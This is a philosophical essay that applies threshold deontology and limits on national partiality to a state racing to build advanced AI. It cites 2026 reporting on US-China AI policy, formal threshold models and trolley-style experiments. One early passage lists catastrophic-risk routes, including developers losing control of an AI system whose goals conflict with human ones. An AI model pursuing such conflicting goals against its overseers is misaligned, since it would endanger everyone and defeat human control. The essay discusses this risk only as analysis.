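# Threshold deontology and the limits of national partiality when an AI race risks global catastrophe

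## Constraints, permissions and thresholds, and the case of a national AI race

Threshold deontology is the view in moral philosophy that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, unless avoiding them would allow a bad enough disaster. Philosophers usually test the view on small invented cases, with one victim and some number of people to save. In the larger case considered here, a state speeds up its work on advanced artificial intelligence to gain an advantage for its own citizens, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that would strike people in every country, including its own.

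### Constraints, permissions and ties to compatriots

Deontology opposes consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one that leaves the world best off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) includes a well-known objection to this view, in which a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs could save all five. If only the number of lives matters, she ought to kill the healthy patient. Almost nobody accepts that, and deontologists explain why with a constraint. A constraint is a rule against a kind of act, here killing the innocent, that holds even when the act would do more good than harm.

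A constraint limits what each person may do, but it does not require anyone to reduce the total number of such acts. So, on the usual view, a person may not kill one innocent even to stop two other people from killing one each. Critics find this paradoxical (if killings are bad, surely fewer are better), and deontologists have no agreed reply. In a race, a government tempted to endanger people can often point out that its rival would endanger more of them, but under a plain constraint this does not make it permissible.

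A permission makes it morally acceptable not to do what is best overall. The standard example is a parent who can save either her own child or two children she does not know. If every life counted equally in her decision, she should save the two. Most people think she may save her own child, and many think she must, because parents have special obligations to their children.

Many people believe that something similar, if weaker, holds among fellow citizens. National partiality means giving the interests of one's own citizens more weight than the equal interests of foreigners. A government probably has a special obligation to its citizens, not merely permission to favor them, because it taxes them and acts in their name. But an agent is also permitted to do whatever it is obligated to do, so "permission" covers both.

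A parent may leave two strangers' children in the water while she rescues her own, but she may not kill a stranger's child for its organs, even if her own child needs them. Her tie to her child determines whom she helps first without removing the constraint on what she may do to others. If the bond between citizens works in the same way, a state may spend its money at home before it spends it abroad, but that bond alone does not justify harming people elsewhere.

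### When rules and freedoms give way

Suppose that someone has hidden a nuclear device, and that many people will die unless A tortures B, who is innocent. An absolutist holds that A may not torture B, however many people would die. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and absolutists accept it literally. In an AI race, the world could actually perish, since human extinction is among the possible outcomes.

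A threshold deontologist thinks that the constraint on torture holds until enough lives depend on breaking it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, A may not torture B to save two people but may do so to save a thousand, provided that the threshold lies between those numbers. Most of the difficulty is in locating the threshold, which the example doesn't do, and philosophers disagree even about whether it is the same for every wrong (a fixed threshold) or higher for graver wrongs (a sliding one). Still, of the six replies to such disasters that the encyclopedia discusses, it considers only absolutism and threshold deontology very plausible. One of the other replies is Bernard Williams's view that such horrors lie beyond morality and that people simply act, which is of little use to a government with months to deliberate.

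Most writing on thresholds concerns constraints, but permissions could just as plausibly have them. A parent may save her own child instead of two others. It is much harder to say that she may save her child instead of a thousand other children, or a city.

Overriding a constraint and overriding a permission have opposite effects on what an agent may do. A constraint is overridden when the consequences of obeying it would be bad enough, and the agent is then free to do what it prohibited, so A may torture B. If a parent's choice to favour her child would be bad enough for other people, her permission to make that choice is overridden, and she must save the strangers. Someone who says that the stakes are too high for ordinary morality could mean either, and in an AI race the difference determines whether high stakes favour speeding up or slowing down.

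### A state that races

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. On this definition, an actor races to AGI when its main aim in AI policy is to get there faster than others. A racing state therefore avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. It seeks a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, for instance by overwhelming them militarily.

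A government can want to win an AI race for decent reasons. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state will win and permanently impose its rule on the rest of the world. Supporters of racing add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so it is better to have it sooner. They also argue that slowing down would delay safety work, because researchers who want to keep AI under control need to study the most capable systems.

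Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe racing as involving a willingness to give up some safety for speed. They define a catastrophic risk as the chance of an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they see several ways such an event could happen. Developers could lose control of a system whose goals conflict with human ones. Whoever controls the system could use it to seize power, or a rival who expects to lose the race could start a war first. More slowly, repeated disruption could break down the institutions that people rely on, or people could hand over so many decisions to AI that they cannot take them back. Most of these disasters would also harm people outside the country that raced.

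The morally relevant risk is the amount by which racing raises the chance of catastrophe compared with the best available alternative. This added risk can be smaller than the total risk, because if a rival would build the same system just as carelessly, one state's restraint removes only part of the danger.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. If they are right, the moral problem is easy, since no amount of partiality towards one's citizens can justify a policy that leaves them worse off. But they argue for the direction of several effects without measuring their size, and they concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, though they doubt that any opponent is. The problem is hard if racing benefits the state's citizens on balance while exposing foreigners to a danger they never agreed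 to. An impartial morality would then favour racing only if the state's victory were much better for the world as a whole. A threshold deontologist can let the state favour its own citizens, within limits.

Unlike a torturer, who intends to hurt his victim, a government racing to build AI does not intend to kill anyone. Some deontologists apply constraints only to intended harm, and on their view good enough results might justify an act that merely risks deaths. Others apply constraints to what an act causes, and a government whose haste leads to a disaster has at least helped to cause it. Anyone who asserts a constraint against endangering foreigners has rejected the first view, because the constraint forbids a state to expose people abroad to a serious risk of death for its own benefit, even if it hopes that no one will die.

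### The race in late 2026

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still doubted that a race to AGI had begun. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He also wrote that Washington had consciously decided not to regulate, and events up to June 2026 support this. In March a White House framework urged Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. In May President Trump postponed an order on voluntary oversight because he thought it would hinder the American lead over China. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary government review 30 days before release.

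In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, led a call to slow the AI race and "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined him, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Trump rejected the idea. He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He told a conference by telephone that the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax. He also warned against slowing AI down, although he was not against some guardrails, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*. He preferred to let technology companies police themselves, without sweeping government restrictions, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

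The US and China also agreed on a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May, as *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) noted. In September they added a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would take place by November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that its agenda was to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct line for serious incidents.

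Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. That day Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*), although he also said that AI had bad elements that needed careful handling. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side announced a major breakthrough, and only days earlier Washington had moved to further restrict China's access to AI technology (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The agreements, as the two governments have described them, do not limit how fast either country builds AI.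 Both leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The exchange closest to the moral question took place in a television interview broadcast on 8 November. Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, reports that the interviewer, columnist Ross Douthat, reminded Trump that industry leaders themselves speak of a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity. Trump answered that China would have the technology, that the risk was less real than people claim, and that his government could manage it. He said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position", a phrase that *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* also quotes.

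Trump's answer makes one claim about whether the risk is real and another about the harm of holding back. If the risk is not real, racing adds no danger and no threshold comes into play, so the only dispute there is whether the industry leaders' estimate is right. The second claim, his remark about China, would still have some force if their 10% estimate were accurate. He called the harm "an unbelievable disadvantage", which is a large loss but not, on its face, a catastrophe.

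### Two thresholds, and catastrophe on both sides

Suppose that racing adds some real danger for everyone but also gives the racing state's citizens some real protection. Threshold deontologists must then explain when favouring compatriots burdens other people so much that it is no longer permitted, and when obeying the constraint against endangering foreigners would have such bad consequences that the constraint no longer applies.

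If racing breaks a constraint that still holds, the state may not race, however much it may favour its own people in other matters. If the danger is too slight or too indirect to break any constraint, the state may favour its own people, and the extent of that permission sets the limit on racing. If the constraint no longer applies because of what a rival would do, the government may still have to show that racing is the right response to that emergency.

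Both sides can appeal to catastrophe. People who want to slow down argue that no tie to compatriots could justify the risk that AI kills everyone, while people who want to race warn of what the world would be like if a rival won. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of the coming decade in AI reportedly influenced US policy circles, wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote this passage as the essence of the view they reject. If Aschenbrenner is right, obeying the constraint could lead to more harm than a threshold deontologist thinks anyone must bear.

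High stakes therefore favour neither side without estimates of how likely each disaster is and how much racing would change those odds. It also matters who would suffer. The disaster Aschenbrenner describes would fall on many nations, so a state could cite it without giving its own citizens extra weight. The disadvantage Trump describes would fall mainly on Americans, so it can justify endangering others only if a state may give its own citizens far more weight than foreigners.

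## How a constraint with a threshold works, and where the line could lie

A threshold deontologist needs a rule for how large a disaster must be to justify breaking a constraint. Two formulas express the main versions of the view.

### A fixed line and a sliding one

Suppose that an act would break a constraint but save lives. Let S be the number of lives it would save and T the threshold. Under a fixed threshold, the act is permissible when

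S ≥ T,

and T is the same whether the act is a lie or a killing. Under a sliding threshold, what counts is the number of lives saved for each victim. If the act has K victims, it is permissible when

S ÷ K ≥ m,

and m rises with the gravity of the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with the difference between stepping on a snail and stepping on a baby: it takes far less to justify the first.

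Suppose the police can disarm a hidden bomb only by wronging an innocent bystander. For illustration, let T be 1,000, and let m be 1 for a lie and 1,000 for a killing. If the bomb threatens 600 people, the fixed rule forbids the police to kill a bystander, as most people would expect, but it also forbids them to lie to one. The sliding rule forbids the killing but allows the lie.

Now suppose the bomb threatens 1,500 people and the only way to stop it would kill three bystanders. Under the fixed rule the police may go ahead, because 1,500 is more than 1,000. They could go ahead even if the plan killed 1,400 bystanders. Under the sliding rule even the plan that kills three is wrong, because it saves only 500 lives for each life taken.

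A defender of the fixed rule can avoid its worst results by counting net lives, so that killing 1,400 people to save 1,500 counts as saving 100. But the rule would still forbid the police to lie to save 600 people. Cook (2017), whose thesis *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* defends the view, thinks that most threshold deontologists let the threshold vary with the constraint, and that ordinary morality does too.

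The two rules differ more as the number of victims grows. A government that fears losing a hundred million lives to a rival would easily meet a fixed threshold of 1,000. Even if the threshold counts net lives saved, the government could kill almost a hundred million people abroad and still meet it. Unless future generations count, the sliding rule with m at 1,000 could never permit an act that killed more than about eight million people, because there are only about eight billion people to save.

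Both formulas count only lives, but governments worry about much else. The philosopher Samantha Brennan gave an account of thresholds in 1995, which Cook sets out and then criticises. She held that no one may infringe a right unless the total at stake is large enough. On her account, a beneficiary's stake counts towards that total only if it reaches some minimum, so no number of minor headaches could help to justify a murder. She also required that at least one beneficiary stand to lose as much as the victim.

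Cook objects with a case in which a million people will each lose a thumb unless somebody cuts off one person's arm. On Brennan's account, the thumbs cannot justify taking the arm, because none of the million would lose as much as an arm. But if one more person's arm is also in danger, all the thumbs may count. This is a good objection to the exact form of Brennan's conditions, but a weaker one to the idea behind them. If she is even roughly right, the prosperity a country would forgo by losing an AI race could not justify killing foreigners, however many citizens would have shared it. If small benefits add up, as Cook thinks, there is no such barrier in principle, and whether the killing is justified depends on how much those benefits weigh.

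### Beyond the line

Threshold deontologists often describe the threshold as the point where consequentialism takes over. Taken literally, this means that the police are forbidden to kill the bystander to save 999 lives but required to do it to save 1,000, since consequentialism always requires the best act.

Cook finds such an abrupt change implausible and replaces the line with a band. For example, killing one person might be optional if it would save between 50 and 100 others, and a duty if it would save more. He suggests that inside the band the reasons for and against killing weigh about the same, and that nobody would blame the agent for either choice. A government inside the band may either break a constraint to avert a disaster or hold back, but beyond the band holding back would be wrong.

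It is also unclear how to count lives once the threshold has been crossed. Suppose that one killing saves 1,200 people from the bomb and that a second killing would save five more. If ordinary consequentialism now applies, the police should kill the second bystander too, because five is more than one. If they apply the sliding rule to each killing separately, they must not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the matter open. Judging each killing separately seems closer to the spirit of threshold deontology, because the first bystander's death does not weaken the second's claim not to die for five strangers.

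Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher and persistent critic of threshold deontology, devised harder cases, which Cook retells. In one, the police may torture an innocent person only to save at least 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture his innocent mother, and he reveals the location of one hostage. Only 99 remain in danger, so it seems the police must stop, even though the torture has saved only one life.

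Cook replies that the torture is one continuing process, which all 100 lives justify from beginning to end. But he accepts that if the terrorist stopped talking after fifty hostages, the torture would never have been permissible. So whether the police act rightly depends on something they cannot know when they begin. A government that breaks a constraint over several years would face the same difficulty, since the danger it set out to avert may shrink, or prove unavoidable, when the harm is half done.

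Johnson (2019) argues in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* that the constraint against killing applies even when a killing is justified. She uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a constraint, which means acting against it rightly or wrongly, and violating it, which means acting against it wrongly. Past the threshold, an agent who acts against a constraint infringes it without violating it.

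To show this, Johnson compares two people who each save 10,000 lives on balance. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to an efficient charity. Janik kills an innocent bystander to reach a detonator planted inside the bystander's body. We admire Claudia if she acts gladly and without hesitation, but something is wrong with Janik if he does. He ought to feel "tragic remorse", the philosopher Stephen de Wijze's term for the guilt and anguish of someone who has done a terrible thing and was right to do it.

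On this account, reparations are often appropriate. Someone who kills past the threshold without remorse has still done her duty, but she has failed to respect her victim fully. Cook agrees that a person who tortures one innocent to save a city should apologise or make amends. He thinks the torture is wrong in itself but right overall, whereas Johnson denies that it is wrong.

A state that endangers foreigners in an emergency could therefore owe them compensation even if it acted rightly, though compensation would be impossible if an AI race killed everyone.

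### The same verdicts from a weighted sum

A little algebra turns the sliding rule into something that looks very different. S ÷ K ≥ m is the same condition as S ≥ m × K, or

S − (m × K) ≥ 0.

A consequentialist who counted every death she herself caused as m deaths would do the same sum. With m at 1,000, she may kill one bystander to save 1,500 people, because 1,500 − 1,000 = 500. She may not kill three to save the same 1,500, because 1,500 − 3,000 = −1,500. Her verdicts always match those of the sliding rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the point to Amartya Sen (1982), though it says only that the equivalence can "perhaps" be shown.

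The weighted sum gives extra weight only to the agent's own killings. If she could prevent five murders by committing one, her sum is 5 − 1,000, and she must refrain. Someone who merely thought murder worse than other deaths would commit it, because five murders are worse than one. Consequentialists generally hold that the good gives everyone the same aims, but this weighting gives each agent a special reason not to kill anyone herself. Critics can use the weighted sum to argue that threshold deontology was consequentialism all along, but a consequentialist who accepts this weighting has conceded most of what deontologists wanted.

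The philosopher Saul Smilansky complains more mildly that the view is a half-and-half mixture and that "pluralism" would be a more honest name for it. Cook answers that a theory on which one murder outweighs fifty deaths is not half-and-half. This part of the dispute is largely about labels. The equivalence with a weighted sum also fails for some versions of the view. A weighted sum makes the better act a duty except in a tie, so it cannot reproduce a band of cases in which either choice is acceptable. Theories that give the same verdicts may also differ on when apologies or remorse are called for.

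But it does matter for the number. Someone who weighted her own killings at 1,000 would have to explain why she had not chosen 900, and deontologists must likewise explain their choice of m.

### One more person in danger

Alexander's best-known case starts just below the threshold. Let T be 1,000, and suppose that 999 people are trapped in a building with the bomb. The police could save them only by killing an innocent bystander. Since 999 is less than 1,000, they must let all of them die. An officer then leads one more person, who was safe until now, into the building. With 1,000 people in danger, the police may kill the bystander and save them all. By endangering somebody else, the police have made it permissible to replace 999 deaths with one. The sliding rule allows the same result when m is 1,000, because the extra person raises the ratio from 999 to 1,000.

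In Alexander's own version, the threshold is 100 lives and the police are one hostage short, so they lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb. The blast might have injured him where he was. Once he is near the bomb, the police may torture the terrorist's mother, and the man escapes unhurt, so he has arguably gained from being lured. Cook replies that luring the man is a wrong in its own right, because the police use him as a means to torture. A hundred lives barely justify the torture and cannot justify the luring as well. Cook also agrees with Alexander that people should not be able to meet the threshold by volunteering to stand near the bomb.

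The weighted sum explains the problem more clearly. At the start, with m at 1,000, doing nothing counts as 999 deaths and killing the bystander counts as 1,000, with or without the extra person, so doing nothing is better. Once the officer has led the extra person in, doing nothing counts as 1,999, because the police would have caused the extra death and it is weighted at 1,000. Killing the bystander still counts as 1,000, so it is now the lesser evil, but only because of what the police did. If they assess the whole plan before they begin, they will never start.

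A threshold deontologist can block the manoeuvre by judging each plan as a whole, or by counting only the danger that would exist without the agent's interference. Even so, if the thousandth person wandered in by accident, his arrival would save everyone else's life. That is uncomfortable, but any rule with a sharp line treats some nearly identical cases differently.

Governments can raise the stakes in this way without meaning to. A state that speeds up its AI programme may frighten its rival into doing the same, then cite the rival's haste as an emergency that justifies setting aside ordinary constraints. If the police may not count the person they led into the building toward the threshold, the state should not be able to count all of a danger it helped create.

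### The charge of arbitrariness

In *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992), Anthony Ellis argues against threshold deontology by asking why the threshold should be 1,000 and not 900 or 2,000. Suppose terrorists will kill their hostages unless you murder somebody else. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, murdering one to save everyone on a full aeroplane. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so it seems that the murder must become right at some number in between. But nobody can justify one number over the next, and this contradicts the claim that the difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

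Ellis sees a deeper problem than the missing number. For a deontologist, murder is wrong because of the kind of act it is, whatever goals it might serve, while concern for the hostages is concern for the goal of fewer deaths. He thinks the wrongness of the act and the value of the goal have no common measure. Speed limits, by contrast, exist to protect life and limb, so when a driver breaks one to get a heart-attack patient to hospital, the rule and the excuse are "in the same currency", and we know roughly what to compare.

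Johnson offers the most promising answer to this part of the argument, although she does not present it as a reply to Ellis. Constraints, she argues, come from respect for the dignity of persons, and the people whom an agent could save have dignity too. Respecting them means taking them seriously in his deliberation, which he does not do if no number of them could change his decision. The threshold stays well above two or three lives because it is harder to justify harm that we do than harm that we allow. If she is right, the claims of the bystander and the hostages rest on the same value and there must be a threshold somewhere, though nothing in the argument favours 1,000 over 900.

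#### A vague line

Ellis thinks the most popular reply is that there is no exact number. Nobody can say how many hairs separate a bald man from one with thinning hair, but the word "bald" still works well. In the same way, the murder might become gradually less wrong as the number of hostages rises, until it is right.

He grants for the sake of argument that wrongness can come in degrees, and he supplies intermediate cases, such as saving 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel, which falls between saving 56 people and saving 57. But he points out that putting the change "roughly between 50 and 60" needs a reason as much as putting it at 57 does, because another person might put it between 7 and 20.

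*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) reaches a similar result about how much sentience or intelligence a being must have before it matters morally. In its terms, a threshold is vague if some cases near it have no definite answer, and arbitrary if nobody can justify its position. A vague zone still has edges, which somebody must justify. Vagueness is harmless when a parent says that the children may play outside until it gets dark, but much harder to accept when it determines how much a being matters or, by extension, whether the police may kill someone.

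Vagueness makes Alexander's case less troubling, since one extra person no longer clearly changes anything. This reply would also be enough for a government if every plausible threshold lay far below the stakes. That could well be true of a fixed threshold. Thomas Nagel once suggested fifty lives as a possible threshold for murder, and a disaster that kills a hundred million people far exceeds even a thousand times that figure. With a sliding threshold, the uncertainty stays serious at any scale. Racing might save three foreigners for each one it kills, which would be enough if m is 2 but not if m is 50.

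#### A picture of a dam

Michael Moore, one of the main defenders of threshold deontology, compares the threshold to the height of a dam. Water rises behind a dam for a long time before any flows over, and bad consequences likewise build up before they override a constraint. The comparison, which Cook reports, helps explain how one more life could make such a difference, since the thousandth life adds to 999 others that already had weight.

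The dam analogy leaves open how high the threshold is. Moore thinks that the threshold for torture is so high that almost no decision a real interrogator faces would reach it, and perhaps none. Its exact position therefore hardly matters for interrogators, because the constraint works as if it were absolute. The position does matter in an AI race, where the feared outcomes are on the scale that Moore's threshold is meant for.

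#### Shared intuitions

Cook concedes that no scale exists for weighing a murder against the deaths it would prevent, and he proposes to locate the threshold without one. Threshold deontology is a theory of commonsense morality, so the line lies wherever common sense puts it. Researchers would ask many people for their considered judgements about many cases and average the answers. As the stakes rise, breaking a constraint becomes permissible where people, on average, start to be unsure about it, and becomes a duty where they are no longer unsure.

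Ellis had already rejected this kind of answer, arguing that a person must be able to judge that her own group is wrong, "and at the deepest level". If everybody agreed on the number 50 but could not say why, Ellis thought, that would be only a strange fact about them. Alexander, too, wanted a deeper explanation of why such an intuition should settle anything. Cook replies that people can revise their judgements after reflection and argument, and that a theory designed to organise common sense need not look for a deeper explanation of it.

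The proposal has a particular weakness when applied to states. Cook expects thresholds to differ between cultures and doubts that any culture's judgement is more correct than another's. So if a government's own people accepted one threshold and the foreigners it endangered accepted a higher one, there would be no fact about which applied, even though the constraint was supposed to protect those foreigners. Cook also sets aside the judgements of absolutists and strict consequentialists as contrary to common sense, which makes agreement seem easier to find than it is.

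#### A difference of degree

If the line is arbitrary, perhaps less should depend on it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* proposes this solution, accepting that thresholds for moral status are arbitrary but indispensable. On this view, crossing a threshold should only moderately change how much a being matters, so a being just below the line should count for almost as much as one just above it. Large differences in how much two beings matter should come from how far apart they are.

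The idea applies fairly well to constraints, though the paper does not apply it to them. If the threshold were about 1,000 lives, killing one person to save five would be gravely wrong, killing one to save 999 would be slightly wrong, and killing one to save 1,001 would be barely justified. Someone who slightly misjudged the threshold would then make only a small mistake, although for the bystander the difference would still be between life and death. The threshold would also still have to be set somewhere, and a person who thinks killing one to save 50 is barely justified would still disagree with someone who thinks it is gravely wrong.

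Ellis recommends learning from the law. Legislators setting a number, such as a speed limit, work out a reasonable range from the purpose of the rule and then pick a point within it. People accept that the choice of point is arbitrary. He suggests thinking of moral requirements as continuous with the law and sharing its aims. Many deontologists will reject this model, since it conflicts with their belief that murder is wrong simply because of what it is. It is more attractive as advice to governments, which already act through laws and treaties. Two governments could agree on a limit to the danger that either may impose on outsiders without first agreeing on why the limit should not be slightly higher.

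### Experiments on where people draw the line

Experiments can address some of Cook's questions. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes work that a team of philosophers and psychologists has begun. Earlier researchers mostly asked whether it is right to kill one person to save five, and classified people by their answer. Someone who would accept killing one to save five but not one to save two is neither a strict consequentialist nor an absolutist, and researchers cannot detect this with a single question.

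In one experiment, a man called Harry can save people from a terrorist attack, but only if one or more bystanders die. Participants read that killing one person would save two, that killing one would save 100, or that killing 99 would save 100. They rated their confidence that Harry should do it on a scale from −5 to 5. Opinion split about evenly on killing one to save two. Most people who read about killing one to save 100 were confident that he should, and most who read about killing 99 to save 100 were confident that he should not.

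These answers do not fit a fixed threshold, because participants gave opposite verdicts on Harry killing one person to save 100 and killing 99 to save 100. The net number of lives saved does not explain the answers either. Killing 99 to save 100 and killing one to save two both leave one more person alive, but people judged them differently. The ratio of people killed to people saved explains the pattern better. When the team kept that ratio at one to two and asked about killing one to save two, 10 to save 20 or 100 to save 200, the average answers were nearly identical.

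The team also varied the probabilities, using what they call the expected ratio:

(lives that might be saved × chance of saving them) ÷ (lives that might end × chance of ending them).

Changing the chance of killing made no difference as long as this ratio stayed the same. When the aim was to save five people, a 1% chance of killing 100 seemed about as acceptable as killing one person for certain. Changing the chance of saving made a large difference. People generally favoured sacrificing four people to save five for certain but opposed sacrificing four for a 1% chance of saving 500, although the expected number of lives saved is five in both cases. If this carries over to states, people will be much less willing to accept a sacrifice for an AI race, which offers only a chance of averting disaster, than for a certain rescue.

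Some results fit neither the sliding rule nor any established theory. To save two people, participants were willing to raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0 to 25%, but not from 75% to 100%, although the increase is the same. They showed no significant preference when choosing between raising the risk from 0 to 95% and raising it from 95% to 100%. The first adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second adds 0.2, so participants were treating the last step to certain death as extraordinarily bad. Nelkin and colleagues suggest that people may have an especially strong right against being exposed to certain death, but acknowledge that deontologists have yet to explain why.

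Answers also depended on how the question was asked. Participants gave the same rating to a plan that would certainly kill one bystander and a plan with a 25% chance of killing four when each person saw only one plan, but they preferred to spread the risk when they saw both. They were also more willing to act in concrete stories about missiles than in abstract ones, so, oddly, they favoured killing four to save five in one study but were neutral about killing one to save two in another.

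The results are a problem for Cook, who holds that a threshold must be high for the view to count as deontology and gives 50 to 1 as an acceptable ratio. The average participant was already undecided at 2 to 1. If ordinary intuitions set the threshold, it may be so low that the resulting theory is not deontological by Cook's standard. Nelkin and colleagues conclude instead that philosophers were wrong to assume that thresholds must be high.

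Both readings need some caution. In the first experiment each participant answered one question, so the researchers measured how the average answer changes with the ratio, not where each person's threshold lies. They asked whether Harry should act, which does not distinguish permission from duty. Several of the studies were also unpublished when the team described them.

This kind of evidence can refute claims about what most people believe, such as the claim that they care only about the total number of deaths. Nelkin and colleagues do not claim that it shows what is right, and a line that moves when someone rewrites the story is unlikely to mark the limit of a person's right to life. The largest group in these stories had 500 people, so even consistent answers about it are weak evidence of what anyone would think, or ought to think, about a hundred million.

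## When a state's permission to favour its own citizens runs out

Racing to build AI can be wrong even if it breaks no moral constraint. A state that spends its money at home while people abroad are in greater need harms nobody, but most people think the neglect becomes unacceptable at some point. A race whose dangers are too slight or too indirect to count as harming foreigners could be unacceptable in the same way. Where that point lies depends on how much extra weight a state may give its own citizens, and on whether that extra weight ever lapses.

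### Why a government may favour its citizens at all

One reason a state may favour its own citizens is the relationship between them. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange calls the special obligations between family members and friends associative duties, and says people may also have them to compatriots. These duties can require more than duties to strangers do. For example, a man might have to risk his life to save his child from a river, but not to save a stranger.

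Lange sets out two objections to duties to favour particular people. The voluntarist objection is that people do not choose their parents, so it seems unfair to bind them to duties they never accepted. The same goes for the country where someone is born. The objection has less force against a government's duties, since its officials chose to take office. The distributive objection is that these duties are unfair to outsiders. If A and B become friends and now owe each other more, C comes second for both of them without having done anything to deserve it. Foreigners whom an AI race endangers are in C's position.

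The other reason is that a government acts on its citizens' behalf, much as a lawyer acts for a client, and this holds even if citizens feel nothing for one another. This reason also suggests a limit on partiality. A lawyer may spend her whole week on one client while other people go without help, but she may not forge evidence against a stranger, because her client has no right to do that either. Likewise, if citizens may not endanger foreigners for their own benefit, they cannot authorise a government to do it for them.

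Both reasons fit the common view that a state has more room to favour its own citizens when it provides benefits than when it causes harm. Suppose a government can build a hospital that will save 100 citizens, or spend the same money on clinics abroad that will save 500 people. Many people would accept building the hospital. Now suppose the government can save 100 citizens by opening a medicine factory whose waste will kill 500 people across the border. Hardly anyone would accept that, though the numbers are the same.

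The view has exceptions. Lange points out that harming someone sometimes takes less justification when the person who benefits is close to the agent. It may be permissible to harm a stranger to give one's sister or child a badly needed benefit, but wrong to do so for another stranger. A parent still may not kill a stranger for an organ her child needs, and Lazar agrees in *Accommodating Options*. Close ties can therefore lower the threshold for harming people only a little, and ties between citizens should lower it even less.

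### A weight or a ceiling

*The Rejection of Consequentialism* (Scheffler 1982) gives the best-known model of a limited permission. Consequentialism demands that people give their own projects only as much attention as those projects deserve from an impersonal point of view. Scheffler softens this demand by letting each person count her own interests M times as heavily as anyone else's. She may then choose an option that is worse for the world, as long as other people lose no more than M times what she would lose by choosing the better one. If M is 10 and she would lose one unit of wellbeing by helping, she may refuse when strangers would gain eight units but not when they would gain twelve.

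Scheffler called the mathematical precision artificial, but he thought ordinary morality was committed to rough weightings of this kind. He did not say how large M should be, and he left open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much others stand to lose.

The model can be applied to a state by putting its citizens in the agent's place, with k as the weight on their interests. Scheffler's rationale does not carry over directly, because it rests on each person having a life to lead and caring about it from the inside, and a state has no such life. A government can reply that its citizens do, and that it acts for them. If k is 5 or more, the government may build the hospital.

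In the other model, a state may favour its citizens until outsiders' losses become large enough. The permission then lapses, and foreigners presumably count as much as citizens do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Moore (2012) and Samantha Brennan (2018) on thresholds of this kind.

The models give different answers when the numbers are very large or very small. Suppose a government can rescue either 200,000 citizens from a flood or 1.5 million foreigners. With k at 10, it may rescue the citizens, because 1.5 million is only 7.5 times 200,000. With a ceiling of one million foreign lives, it must rescue the foreigners. If the choice is between one citizen and 500 foreigners, the government must save the foreigners under the weight but may save the citizen under the ceiling. Few people would accept that last result, so a ceiling is more plausible as an addition to a weight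 than as a replacement for one.

Lazar describes a case that fits either model. A runaway trolley is heading for five strangers, and he can save them only by diverting it onto a track where it will kill his son. He thinks diverting it would be wrong. With 50 or 100 strangers, diverting it might be morally better but would not be required. With enough strangers it would be required, although people would largely excuse a father who could not do it. Lazar does not insist on the numbers, but they are a useful guide to k. If a parent may put his son ahead of roughly a hundred strangers, and the tie between citizens is much weaker, k should be far below 100, and a weight of 10 is already fairly generous.

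The weight can also depend on what a state has promised. Scheffler suggests that someone who makes a promise ordinarily gives up the right to put her own interests ahead of those of the person she promised. She may break the promise if that is better overall, but not just because it is better for her. By extension, a state that had signed a treaty limiting AI development could leave it for the good of the world but not merely for the good of its citizens.

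Scheffler rejected a cruder permission, which he called a protected zone. It would let people do whatever they liked for, say, half of the time and make them serve the general good for the other half. He objected that it would place no moral limits on what people did in the free half. A government that treats its AI policy as nobody else's business is claiming a protected zone, and the same objection applies if what it does at home could kill people abroad.

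### Harming others for gain

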